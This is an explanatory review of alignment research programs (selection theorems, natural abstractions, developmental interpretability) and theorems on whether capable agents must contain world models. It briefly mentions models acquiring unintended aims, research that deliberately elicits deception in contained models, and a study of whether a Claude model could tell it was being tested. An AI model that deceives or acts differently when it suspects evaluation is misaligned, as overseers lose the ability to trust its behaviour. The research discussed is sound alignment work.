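# Selection Theorems, Natural Abstractions and Developmental Interpretability: Agent Theory Put to Empirical Test

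## What are the three programs, and by what two standards are they judged?

Selection theorems, the natural abstraction hypothesis and developmental interpretability are three research programs in AI alignment, the field that works on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. They combine mathematics about agents, concepts and learning, respectively, with experiments on neural networks. All three began between 2021 and 2023, in or near a tradition called agent foundations, whose members hold that people must work out what goals, beliefs and agents are before they can reliably align a powerful AI system. Much of that tradition's best-known work is pure theory. The three programs' proponents promised more than theory, so this report judges the programs by two standards: whether they make anything clearer and whether they are useful.

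### Agents on paper, networks in practice

Agent theory studies idealized decision makers. In the usual model, an agent has beliefs, written as a probability P(s | a) for each state s of the world given an action a, and goals, written as a utility U(s) for each state. Its decision rule is to take the action with the highest expected utility, EU(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · U(s).

The best-known argument for this model comes from coherence theorems. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for any swap it prefers. Starting with cherries, it pays for bananas, then for apples, then for cherries again, which leaves it three pennies poorer than if it had refused every trade. *Selection Theorems* (John Wentworth, 2021) gives the general form of the argument, in which any strategy that no other strategy dominates is equivalent to maximizing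 expected utility.

Neural networks are made differently. A network is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Developers measure its error on a set of examples with a single number, the loss. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. Training lowers the loss, usually by gradient descent. A computer works out whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is all the parameters, L is the loss and η is the step size. After many steps, the network performs well. The developers chose the data, the loss and the general shape of the network, but nobody wrote in a goal, a belief or a decision rule.

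Whether anything deserving those names forms during training is an empirical question, and there are good reasons to doubt that theorems about ideal agents settle it. The coherence result concerns only behaviour, so an agent that acts as if it maximized a utility function need not contain one. The result also rests on strong assumptions. In a review posted under Wentworth's post, the commenter DragonGod pointed out that coherence theorems assume preferences are fixed over time, complete (the agent can rank any two options) and indifferent to the path by which an outcome came about. Neither people nor financial markets fit that description, although markets are hard to exploit. DragonGod also doubted that "agent" is the right word for a language model that has only been trained on text. If it isn't, theorems about agents may not apply to the systems that matter.

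*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the field, raises a different kind of difficulty, which is that a real system is part of the world it reasons about and smaller than that world. Traditional models place the agent outside its environment and assume that it can represent that environment in every detail and doesn't need to reason about itself.

Interpretability researchers try to find out what is inside a network. As a network processes an input, it produces intermediate numbers called activations, which are as unreadable at first sight as its parameters. Researchers can train a simple classifier to read some property off the activations (probing), or add a chosen pattern to them and watch the behaviour change (steering). Mechanistic interpretability is the more ambitious branch. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes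 its aim as understanding a network's computational mechanisms. Agent theorists long lacked a place to look for the parts they posit, and mechanistic interpretability gives them one.

### The three programs

Wentworth began the selection theorems program in September 2021. The idea is that training, evolution and markets all select for performance, so one might prove what kinds of internal structure such selection favours without knowing the details of the process. In the founding post, Wentworth made only a modest commitment to experiment. He listed "empirical verification" as one way to contribute, meaning to "check that an existing theorem works as expected on some real system". He thought such checks most useful when they fail, and said he had no great example of this approach from his own work.

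The natural abstraction hypothesis is also Wentworth's, and he meant it to be tested by experiment from the start. In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021), he argues that complicated things in the physical world can be summarized compactly, that most of the high-level concepts people use are such summaries, and that other minds would learn them as well. If so, an AI system would probably have a concept of a tree, and perhaps of a human being, close enough to ours to work with. He called the hypothesis "mainly an empirical claim, which needs to be tested in the real world", but conceded that the tools for testing it did not yet exist. Wentworth's two programs are parts of one plan. In episode *15* (2022) of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, he discussed abstraction as his route to understanding agency.

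Developmental interpretability has a different origin from the other two programs. *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, by Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, set out the agenda in July 2023, and its research organisation is Timaeus, which Jesse Hoogland directs. The program studies a network through the stages in which its structure forms during training. It uses singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that covers models in which different parameter settings can produce the same predictions. The theory does not involve agents. The program's supporters are committed to practice, as their division of labour shows. In AXRP's episode *38.2* (2024), Hoogland explained that the mathematician Daniel Murfet and his students concentrate on the theory, while Timaeus works on applying the theory's tools and "scaling them up to frontier models as quickly as possible".

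### Conceptual clarity

Nate Soares (2018) makes the fullest case for clarity as a goal in its own right in *2018 update: our new research directions*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had published a research agenda on agent foundations four years earlier. He calls this goal "deconfusion", meaning becoming able to think about a subject without constantly lapsing into nonsense. One of his examples is infinity. As a child he could not explain coherently what happens when one subtracts infinity from both sides of "eight plus infinity equals infinity", and he thinks the best mathematicians of 1700 could not have either. By the age of twenty he could, because later mathematicians had produced better concepts that he could simply learn. He tells a similar story about electromagnetism, where Michael Faraday needed hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams to convey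 intuitions that James Clerk Maxwell later put into three lines.

Soares thought that AI was in its Faraday period, or earlier. He admitted that if pressed to say what "optimization" means, or what it would mean to "aim" an AI system at a task, he would have to take care not to talk nonsense. His example is AlphaGo, which reasons about a Go board rather than the world. That seems to be part of why nobody fears it. But Soares could not say what makes an internal model a model of the world, or why a hunter-gatherer's muddled picture of a forest full of spirits seems to qualify while a model of a chessboard does not.

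Lacking an answer would not stop developers from building capable systems, either. Evolution produced human intelligence without using any concepts, and humans then invented birth control, which works against the reproductive success they were selected for. Soares feared that gradient descent would likewise produce capable systems with aims that nobody intended.

He admitted that this gives an outsider little to inspect. Research results excited him because of the confusion they removed, "not the ML/engineering power they directly enable", and the evidence of such progress was, for now, mostly abstract argument. *Deconfusion*, an introductory page on the subject, draws the same contrast with practical research and reports the usual reply, that robust applications will need the deeper understanding first. That may well be right, but a researcher can feel less confused without being so, and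 we know only in hindsight that Cantor and Maxwell were not among the failures.

Wentworth offered a sharper criterion in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022). He starts from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking what it stands for once people optimize for it. In his story, a Soviet factory makes tiny, useless nails when rewarded for their number and lumps of steel when rewarded for their weight. An AI system that optimizes hard for human approval would fail in the same way on a larger scale. He thinks the remedy is to find the "True Name" of a concept, a mathematical formulation that keeps working under heavy optimization.

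Wentworth's example of success is mutual information. An engineer who wants a device to leak nothing by radio might require zero correlation between the radio signal and the signals inside, but that is a poor proxy. If X takes the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability and Y = X², the correlation is zero even though X determines Y. Mutual information, defined as I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))], is about 0.92 bits here, and it is zero only when the two variables are independent. If the engineer achieves zero mutual information, no eavesdropper can learn anything about the internal signals from the radio signal by any method of analysis. Wentworth wanted equally good formulations of goals, optimization, world models and abstraction.

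Wentworth's "acid test" for a definition is to prove, "both empirically and mathematically", that systems which satisfy it also have the other properties people expect of the concept. This goes well beyond what Soares asked for. By Wentworth's standard, a concept isn't fully clarified until someone has tried it on real systems.

### Practical usefulness

Since 2018 alignment researchers have also argued over whether intelligence is more like momentum or evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum in one equation and prove things about it. Biologists need the concept of fitness, but they cannot calculate an organism's fitness from a few simpler traits, because it depends on the whole organism and its surroundings. Theorems about ideal agents should hold approximately for real ones if intelligence resembles momentum, but if it resembles fitness, the theorems could be true and still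 be almost useless for understanding any system that anyone builds.

The obvious evidence favours fitness, since brains and neural networks are both messy. But people cope with many problems that evolution never prepared them for, which suggests that they rely on something more general. A sceptic can reply that animals also thrive in new habitats, and that this doesn't make fitness any easier to formalize. Some theorists take a middle position. They expect only a rough qualitative understanding of real systems, not precise predictions, and think that this would still help with safety. At least one early sceptic has since moved close to the view he doubted. The analogy alone could hardly settle the matter, which is a good reason to run experiments.

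Beren (2022), in *Alignment needs empirical evidence*, made that argument without giving up on theory. He reasoned that only theory is general enough to cover systems that do not exist yet, but that theory has historically needed a great deal of evidence and constant contact with practice in science. He proposed deliberately producing deception and similar failures in existing models, under containment, and measuring them.

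A stricter version of the standard came from within interpretability research. In late 2025 Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) calls for work on problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well, with progress measured on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on current models that stand in for the real safety goal. The team still allows curiosity-driven research, but sets a time limit and uses a proxy task to check the results. It also advocates what it calls "method minimalism", which means starting with prompting, probing, steering or reading the model's written reasoning, and designing a new method only after these have failed.

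In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) supported the change with a case from the AI company Anthropic. Researchers there were studying whether a Claude Sonnet model could tell it was being tested, and plain steering worked better than more complex methods. This single case does not show that simpler methods work better in general. According to his interviewer, Robert Wiblin, Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability is probably dead.

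The advocates of the two standards distrust each other's evidence, with some reason. Proxy tasks are open to Wentworth's central argument that proxies fail under optimization pressure, perhaps just when systems become powerful enough to be dangerous. Nanda's team can answer that a definition no one has tried on a network may not describe anything in any network.

Not everyone accepts that one body of work should satisfy both standards. *Agent foundations*, an essay by a researcher in the field, describes the work as neither mathematics, where a theorem need not reflect anything real, nor science, where correct predictions validate a theory. Others object more bluntly that a program that tries to be both theoretical and empirical risks doing each badly. If agent foundations can succeed without experiments, they argue, it should get rid of its bad theory rather than ground it in experiments.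 If it can't, the valuable part should become ordinary empirical research.

### Six checks

None of these writers supplies a checklist. The six checks below are this reference's own, drawn from what the advocates ask for. Three concern clarity:

- Are the terms defined, well enough that two people applying them to the same system would agree?
- Have researchers proved something from stated assumptions?
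- Do those assumptions hold, at least roughly, of trained networks?

The other three concern usefulness:

- Have researchers tested, on trained networks, a prediction that could have failed?
- Did the method beat a simpler one at the same task?
- Has anyone used it to train or audit a system?

The question about assumptions belongs under clarity because the aim is to remove confusion about AI systems that people build, and a theorem about agents with unlimited memory can be true without applying to those systems. An assumption that holds only roughly does little harm if the conclusion is then only slightly wrong, but somebody has to show that this is the case.

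A pattern that researchers notice in their data and explain afterwards may suggest a test, but it does not count as one. The simpler method has to be one that a competent engineer would have tried anyway, such as using a probe or checking the loss curve. A method counts as used only if a developer or auditor relied on it in work on a real system, so a demonstration on a small network built for the purpose does not count.

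Soares would probably object that it is too early to ask the practical questions, as it would have been to ask them of Faraday. The objection has some force, and it is stronger for younger programs. In 2026, developmental interpretability is three years old and the two programs Wentworth founded are five.

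## What is a selection theorem, and what became of the original program?

In *Selection Theorems*, Wentworth defined a selection theorem as a result about "what agent type signatures will be selected for" in some broad class of environments. In programming, a function's type signature specifies the kinds of input it takes and output it returns. "Add 1" and "multiply by 2" have the same signature because each takes a number and returns a number. For Wentworth, an agent's type signature describes what parts the agent has, what passes between those parts and the environment, and how the parts correspond to the underlying physical system.

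A cleaning robot's goal might rank states of the world, so that the robot prefers a clean room to a dirty one. If the goal ranks camera images instead, a photograph of a clean room held up to the lens will rank as high as the room itself. *Understanding Selection Theorems*, an introduction to the program from May 2022, describes a robot with a similar flaw, which behaves as if it were in whatever room a photograph shows. The coherence theorems use a third type of goal, in which utilities attach to the outcomes of bets that the theorist has specified beforehand. Wentworth suspects that human goals are a fourth type, and concern latent variables in people's own models of the world. For example, a woman who wants her friend to be happy never observes happiness directly. She infers it from what her friend says and does, but she would not be content if someone had paid her friend to smile. Anyone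 trying to find or change an AI system's goal needs to know which of these types to look for.

A selection theorem usually assumes some of an agent's type signature and derives the rest. Much of its appeal is that it need not describe the process of selection. DragonGod, in his review of the post, compared the program to the study of algorithms. A program that sorts n items by comparing pairs has to distinguish n! possible orderings. Each comparison has two outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ orderings, and any such program on any computer needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, or roughly n log₂ n. DragonGod hoped for equally general guarantees about the safety of AI systems, derived from the training objective without regard to the details of training. Wentworth expected the theorems to merge eventually into a few "Fundamental Theorems of Agency", and thought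 that good enough ones would largely solve the hardest parts of alignment.

### Two older results, read as selection theorems

Wentworth's main illustration is the coherence theorem. The trader who lost three pennies by swapping fruit in a circle had incoherent preferences, and a similar argument applies to beliefs. Suppose an agent will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains tomorrow, and 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it stays dry. A bookmaker who sells it both tickets collects $1.10 and pays out a dollar whatever the weather. The agent loses ten cents either way, so refusing the tickets dominates buying them. If its two prices added up to less than a dollar, the bookmaker could profit by buying the tickets from the agent instead. The agent is protected from a certain loss only if its prices add up to a dollar, as probabilities add up to one.

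In the general argument, a strategy is a list of payoffs, uₛ for each state s of the world. A strategy is undominated if no alternative does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. If the agent can also mix strategies, and the payoff of a mixture in each state is the average of the payoffs of the strategies in it, then the available lists form a convex set. Every undominated strategy therefore maximizes Σₛ pₛuₛ for some nonnegative weights pₛ that sum to one. These weights satisfy the rules of probability, so the sum is an expected utility. In this version, the theorist assumes the bets and the payoffs and derives the agent's beliefs. Other versions derive the utility function as well.

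Wentworth tried to apply the result to financial markets, and its failure there led him to the "subagents" argument. The argument concerns agents with internal state, whose choices depend on their own past. For example, an agent might score every option on two utility functions and accept a swap only if it raises one score without lowering the other. If this agent starts with C, which scores (1, 1), it will swap for either A (2, 1) or B (1, 2), whichever it is offered first, and then refuse the other.

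No single utility function fits this behaviour. If the agent were maximizing one, its refusal to trade A for B or B for A would mean it was indifferent between them, so it would trade B for a slightly improved A, at (2.1, 1). It refuses that trade too. Yet a cycle of trades can't drain it of money, because each trade it accepts improves one score without reducing the other, so it never returns to where it began. Its final choice is Pareto optimal, meaning that no available option improves one score without reducing another. The agent resembles a committee in which each member has a veto. Wentworth concluded that agents with internal state will generally have goals of this form.

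Both arguments show which strategies are dominated, but not which ones training will find. Wentworth knew this, and inferred that a dominated strategy will lose out to the one that dominates it "all else equal". For a trained network, many other things are not equal. Training corrects only the mistakes that show up in the loss. If the training data never include a circle of trades, a network with circular preferences can have the same loss as one without them, so the gradient favours neither. Even when a mistake does raise the loss, gradient descent may be unable to reach the better strategy from its starting point.

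The Kelly criterion, another result on Wentworth's list, comes closer to a claim about selection. A gambler repeatedly bets a fraction f of her wealth, at even odds, on a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. Her wealth grows at an average logarithmic rate of 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f), which peaks at about 2 percent per bet when f = 0.2. Staking everything on every bet gives a higher expected wealth, but almost certain ruin. Over a long series of bets, the gambler who stakes a fifth will almost surely overtake anyone who always stakes some other fraction, so a market would select for her rule. This result applies only to bettors who keep reinvesting their winnings. The coherence theorem also needs something like money, a resource that everyone can measure and exchange. *Understanding Selection Theorems* objects that the theorist has to specify this resource, and that reproductive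 fitness, the nearest thing in biology, is a label people apply, not a physical quantity.

### Does selection produce modules?

The program's most sustained attempt at experiments was on modularity. A system is modular if its parts have many internal connections and few connections to each other. Animals are modular, with separate hearts and livers, but simulated evolution usually produces non-modular designs. If training tended to put a network's goals in a separate module, researchers could look for that module and inspect it.

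In 2005 the biologists Kashtan and Alon proposed that changing environments cause modularity to evolve. Wentworth summarized their work in *Evolution of Modularity*. They first evolved logic circuits to compute one fixed function, and the circuits were not modular. They then changed the goal every 20 generations, with each new goal combining many of the same sub-goals. Modular circuits appeared, and they reached a given level of performance sooner than circuits with a fixed goal. In a second experiment, they evolved small neural networks that received patterns on an eight-pixel "retina". The task alternated between detecting a pattern on the left *and* the right and detecting one on the left *or* the right. The networks reportedly evolved a module for each side and a small final part that combined the two answers, so only this part had to change when the goal did. Kashtan and Alon explained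 that alternating goals drive a population towards a region where good solutions to each goal lie close together. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) later gave a simplified, exactly solvable model of such evolution.

At the 2022 AI Safety Camp, a small team mentored by Wentworth set out to turn this finding into a selection theorem that would specify when modularity arises in any kind of system. According to the *Selection Theorems* sequence on modularity, the work continued afterwards with funding from the Centre for Effective Altruism. The team started from the argument that a modular network can adapt to a modular change of goal by altering one module. If that module holds a tenth of the parameters, the optimizer has a tenth as many dimensions to search.

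First the team needed a measure. Biologists use a quantity from the study of graphs,

Q = (1/2m) Σ [Aᵥw − kᵥkw/2m] δ(v, w),

where the sum runs over all pairs of nodes v and w. A is 1 if an edge joins the pair and 0 otherwise, k is the number of edges at a node, m is the total number of edges, and δ is 1 if both nodes belong to the same module. Q therefore compares the edges inside modules with the number that chance would produce. Two triangles joined by a single edge score about 0.36 when each triangle counts as a module, and zero when the whole graph counts as one.

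A neural network is not a graph of this kind, so researchers have to choose how to turn its parameters into edges, and the team found no choice that was clearly right. Two strong connections may cancel each other out, in which case Q indicates communication where there is none. One conversion showed significant modularity in a network where another showed none. Mutual information looked more promising, but two parts that never communicate can still share a lot of it if each retains enough detail to reconstruct the input. The team's definition of a modular change of goal was also flawed. A reader pointed out, and the team agreed, that if a tenth of a network's parameters determine all of its behavior, one can move between any two goals by changing only that tenth, so every change would count as modular.

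In its first experiments, the team also failed to reproduce the retina result. Its networks were tangled under both fixed and alternating goals, whatever mutation rate, population size or selection strategy it used. The team did not attempt the logic circuits, and its retina experiment was not an exact replication because it had simplified the selection procedure. The team suggested that switching repeatedly between the same two goals might favour networks finely tuned to that switch, with no need for modules. But it could not rule out that its search had simply missed the modular solutions.

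Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) had obtained modules on the same retina task by a different route. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, they kept the goal fixed and added selection for short connections. After 25,000 generations the median Q was 0.42, compared with 0.18 when only performance counted. The left and right inputs fell into separate modules in 56 percent of runs with the added selection and in none without it. When Clune and colleagues then changed the goal from "and" to "or", the networks that had evolved with the added selection adapted in a median of 3 generations, and the others in 65. They reported that a separate group had reproduced the main result in computer chip design. Alternating goals also raised modularity in Clune and colleagues' own runs, provided the goals changed fast enough, so the 2022 failure doesn't refute Kashtan and Alon, though it suggests that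 the effect depends on details.

One such detail may be the way mutations work. Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013), in *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, found that the usual way of mutating a connection in simulations, adding a random number to its strength, produces modules only in special situations. This casts doubt on DragonGod's assumption that two processes with the same objective, design space and optimizing power are interchangeable for the purposes of a theorem. The evidence from simulated evolution suggests that the structure that emerges depends on the mechanism of variation as well as the goal, and gradient descent varies a network in yet another way.

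In June 2022 the team, which had many theories but only one person writing code, published ten experiments that it hoped others would run. In one, a network would look at two handwritten digits and compute a weighted sum of them, with weights that kept changing during training so that the network could not tune itself to any particular change. Other experiments would test whether larger networks are more modular, whether noise encourages modules, and whether modular solutions sit in broader valleys of the loss landscape. The team reported early support for the claim about broad valleys, from simple networks on the retina task.

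A reader then ran a small version of the digits experiment. The reader changed one digit of each pair and measured how far the network's activations moved, expecting much of the activity in a modular network to stay the same. The average movement was about 0.68 with a fixed sum and 0.55 with changing weights, over roughly four runs each. In some further runs the network learned nothing. The drop of about a fifth was in the predicted direction, but the reader was dissatisfied with the measure and unsure whether the drop was large. In July the team was still looking for the "True Name" of modularity.

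### Parameter decomposition

Lucius Bushnaq, a member of the 2022 team, later worked on dividing networks into parts directly. He co-wrote *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition. The method treats all of a network's parameters as one long vector and writes it as a sum of simpler vectors, called components. Training adjusts the components so that as few as possible matter for any one input and researchers can remove the rest, in any combination, without changing the output much.

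*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the computation the method needs and checked it by removing components at random. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) used a harsher check that searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage. They applied it to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Many of the resulting pieces had roles that a person could describe, and some spanned several attention heads, the built-in units that move information between words. As a proof of concept, they used the pieces to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions. They also report a better balance between simplicity and accuracy than transcoders, the main rival, which replace a network's layers with simpler functions that imitate them.

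Bushnaq and colleagues call a network modular if it has distinct parts that do different things on different inputs. This definition avoids the problem that made Q fail, because it doesn't require turning the network into a graph first. But they assume modularity, on the grounds that a network without it could not be decomposed at all, and they concede in a footnote that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist in networks of realistic size. Parameter decomposition is a way to find modules if they are there, whereas the 2022 team wanted to prove when selection favours them. The two efforts share an author and an interest in modularity, though Bushnaq and colleagues present their method as a development of earlier decomposition methods, not of selection theorems.

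### Objections and replies

While summarizing the founding post for the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah raised a difficulty he had written about before, that coherence arguments on their own rule out no behavior. The trader who swaps fruit in circles could be maximizing a utility function that gives 1 to exactly that series of swaps and 0 to every other. Calling the trader irrational requires a further assumption, such as that it values pennies only for what they buy.

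Wentworth also criticized the theorems. Shah's draft summary argued that developers will tend to build undominated agents, and that these will look like expected utility maximizers. Wentworth accepted the inference as valid, but pointed out that the same reasoning applied to evolution would make humans utility maximizers, which they are not. He blamed the theorems' hidden assumptions, above all that the agent has no internal state, and added that agents trained on games often do have internal state. Shah amended his summary in response. By this argument, the best-known selection theorem cannot support a conclusion about people or about many trained networks, and Wentworth took that as a reason to look for better theorems.

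Shah also asked how such theorems would help solve alignment if alignment turned out to be hard. Wentworth replied that researchers do not know what kind of thing human values are, so they do not know what they are trying to align AI systems with. They also do not know what an unwanted agent inside a trained network would look like, so they cannot search for one reliably. He said a theorem about type signatures could help with both problems. Shah remained more interested in studying particular routes to advanced AI, but he thought the program was more useful than other proposed kinds of alignment research.

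Another commenter doubted that there is one correct type to discover, since people can model human beliefs as a list of propositions or as probabilities, depending on the task. Wentworth answered that the system being modeled limits the choice. If a predictive model predicts either a very high or a very low value, asking for its single best estimate will produce a number in the middle, to which the model assigns low probability. This example seems to show that some summaries are bad, but it does not show that only one is good, and the program's larger ambitions require something close to that.

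DragonGod doubted that "agent" describes the systems that matter, and proposed widening the program from agents to "artifacts", meaning any product of an optimization process. Some theorems would let researchers infer the kind of artifact from the objective, and others the objective from the artifact. The wider program would cover language models trained only on text, whether or not they are agents. It would also cover the number 1.41421356237, which DragonGod lists as an artifact of Newton's method for finding square roots. A theorem that holds for both that number and the human brain is unlikely to reveal much about goals. Wentworth's narrower program at least still addresses goals, and he had listed whether agent-like behaviour implies an agent-like architecture among the open questions.

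The last objection is that little research followed. A reviewer of the founding post, writing a couple of years later, still thought it valuable, chiefly for the lesson that any argument from coherence should end in a claim about selection, but had seen little work on selection theorems since. Posting patterns on LessWrong, the forum where Wentworth published the program, support this. In June 2026 the forum's *Selection Theorems* tag covered 20 posts, 13 of them from 2021 and 2022, though the tag misses work that appeared elsewhere or was never labelled. Four of the seven later posts explain other researchers' theorems about when an agent must contain a model of its world.

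## Must a capable agent contain a model of its world?

The question behind those theorems long predates Wentworth's program. In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a proof titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Many readers took it to mean that anything that controls a system well, whether a thermostat or a brain, must contain a model of that system. If this were true of AI systems, safety researchers would know in advance that every capable agent contains a description of what its actions will do, and they could look for that description and check it.

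### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby considered a system in some state S, a regulator that responds with an action R, and an outcome Z that depends on both. A good regulator minimizes the entropy of Z, making the outcome as predictable as possible. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, point out that the theorem then establishes only that some optimal regulator acts as a deterministic function of the system's state.

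That function can be trivial. Suppose a room's temperature depends on its heater and not on the weather. Leaving the heater off makes the temperature perfectly predictable, and "always off" is a constant, deterministic function of the weather. The controller is therefore a model of the weather by Conant and Ashby's definition, although nobody could learn anything about the weather from it.

Wentworth proposed a repair in 2021. His regulator receives some evidence about the system and must store whatever it will need in memory before it finds out which of many games it will play. Suppose a forecaster's evidence makes the chance of rain 60 percent on one day and 70 percent on another. If one of the games is a bet worth taking only when the chance exceeds 65 percent, she must act differently on the two days, so her notes for them must differ. With a rich enough set of games, the notes must distinguish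 any two bodies of evidence that give different probabilities for S, and a reader could in principle reconstruct those probabilities from the notes. In this version, the regulator has to store this information because it doesn't know in advance which part it will need. But the result covers only regulators that play every game perfectly, which no real system does.

### Agents that cope with a changed world

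Richens and Everitt of Google DeepMind relaxed that requirement. They asked whether an agent that copes with changes in its environment must have learned what causes what. They described the environment as a causal Bayesian network, which has variables, an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, and the probability of each variable's values given its causes. A change is an intervention that alters a variable by a rule depending only on that variable's own value, such as fixing the value, shifting it or swapping yes for no. The agent knows which intervention has taken place, observes some of the variables and makes one decision. Its regret δ is the expected utility of the best policy minus that of its own.

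The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its utility, and that the best decision depends on the environment's probabilities. It also assumes that regret stays below δ for every such intervention on every variable and every random mixture of interventions. If δ is zero, the agent's decisions are enough to identify all the arrows and probabilities among the variables that influence its utility, except in a vanishingly small set of finely tuned environments. If δ is small, the error in each probability grows in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may go undetected.

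The proof relies on finding the mixtures at which the agent switches decisions. Suppose a monitor scores a point for correctly reporting whether a pump is leaking, without inspecting the pump. It should report "leaking" whenever the chance of a leak exceeds 0.5. An experimenter tells it that a saboteur opens a leak with probability q and otherwise does nothing. If the natural chance of a leak is p, the chance is now q + (1 − q)p. If the monitor switches its report from "sound" to "leaking" at q = 0.375, then 0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5, so p = 0.2.

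The experimenter can then repeat the exercise with a pump that someone has forced to run hot, again using the monitor's one-word reports. If the switch now comes at q = 0.2, the chance of a leak in a pump forced to run hot is 0.375, so heat causes leaks. If leaks caused heat instead, forcing the pump to run hot would not have moved the switch.

Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret. They measured how errors in the recovered model vary with regret in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden binary variables. The theorem's main weakness is its broad assumption that the agent can cope with interventions on everything that affects its utility, including things it can't see. The theorem also leaves out tasks in which the agent's actions change the world, such as moving a box, which make up most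 of what people want agents to do. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such tasks.

### Reading a model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related theorem for agents whose actions do change the world. The environment has a finite number of states, and taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a probability P that does not change over time. They define a world model as a set of estimates of these transition probabilities. They assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, sees the current state, and does not act at random.

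Here the agent has to cope with new goals rather than new environments. A goal is either a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best attainable. If δ is 0.2, its chance of success on each of these goals is at least 80 percent of the best attainable.

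Suppose an investigator wants to know the probability that a door opens when a robot pushes it. She asks the robot to raise one arm and then push the door 100 times. The robot succeeds if it raises its left arm and the door opens at most k times, or if it raises its right arm and the door opens more than k times. Its choice of arm commits it to one alternative, so the investigator learns which one it is pursuing before it touches the door.

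If the door opens with probability 0.3, the chance that it opens at most 29 times in 100 is about 0.46, and the chance that it opens at most 30 times is about 0.55. The best possible robot therefore raises its right arm for every k up to 29 and its left arm from 30 onwards. The investigator sees the switch at 30 and divides by 100 to get an estimate of 0.3. A robot with a δ of 0.2 may sometimes choose the less likely alternative, but only if that alternative is at least 80 percent as likely as the other, so it must switch at 29, 30 or 31.

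In general, the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

Each push takes two subgoals, reaching the door and getting the required result, and the opening move adds one more, so 100 pushes correspond to a depth of 201. The bound on the error in the door's estimated probability is then about 0.046 for a perfect robot and 0.051 for one with a δ of 0.2. A robot that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one has the same bound as the perfect robot at 100 pushes if its competence extends to 1,000 pushes.

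The bound is much weaker for rare events. If the door opens once in a thousand pushes, a test with 100 pushes allows an error of about 0.003, three times the probability itself. An agent can meet the assumption without having learned how often rare events happen, and a safety auditor may most need to know about rare accidents.

Agents that plan only one step ahead need no model of the world. Suppose one button turns on a lamp with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.5. The best agent presses the first, but it would do the same if the probabilities were 0.2 and 0.1. An observer can infer from its choice which button is better, but cannot bound either probability. Richens and colleagues proved that this holds for every goal the agent must achieve with its first action, even if the agent is optimal.

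This is a stronger kind of result than the coherence theorems, which assign an agent beliefs that fit its choices, whether or not those beliefs are true. Richens and colleagues note that one may be able to fit beliefs and a utility function even to a policy of acting at random. Their own procedure recovers the environment's actual probabilities. They conclude that no "model-free" route leads to general agents, so training an agent only to act does not let developers avoid the difficulty of having it learn how the world works.

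### The experiment

To test the extraction, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and five actions, each with at most five possible results. They trained ten agents at each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour in the environment. They used a simplified procedure that compares unbroken runs of successes with unbroken runs of failures.

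For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.066 when the goals had a maximum depth of 10. It fell to 0.034 at depth 50, but only to 0.031 at depth 600. For agents with only 500 steps, the error never fell below 0.155. The remaining error probably comes from the agents rather than the extraction. Ten thousand random steps allow about 100 trials of each combination of state and action, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 trials gives an average error of about 0.03.

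Every agent also failed completely at some goals. This violated the theorem's assumption so badly that the bound guaranteed nothing, yet the extraction still worked. When Richens and colleagues measured competence by average regret instead, the error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which an agent kept its average regret to 0.04. The theorem predicts the same rate for worst-case regret. This is encouraging because it is hard to imagine an agent that never fails badly at anything.

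But the agents were model-based, so each one learned an explicit model from its experience and used it to choose its actions. The extraction procedure used only those choices, which makes the experiment a fair test of whether investigators can recover a model they know is there. Testing the claim in the paper's title would require an agent trained without an explicit model, preferably a neural network, and a comparison between its competence and the accuracy of whatever the investigators extracted.

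### Agents that randomize or cannot see

Many AI systems choose some of their actions at random, and few see the whole state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops the requirements that agents act deterministically and observe the full state. Agents may randomize if δ is below one half. This limit is needed because a robot that tosses a coin to decide which arm to raise succeeds at least half as often as the best possible robot, whatever the value of k, yet its choices reveal nothing about the door. Below the limit, the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

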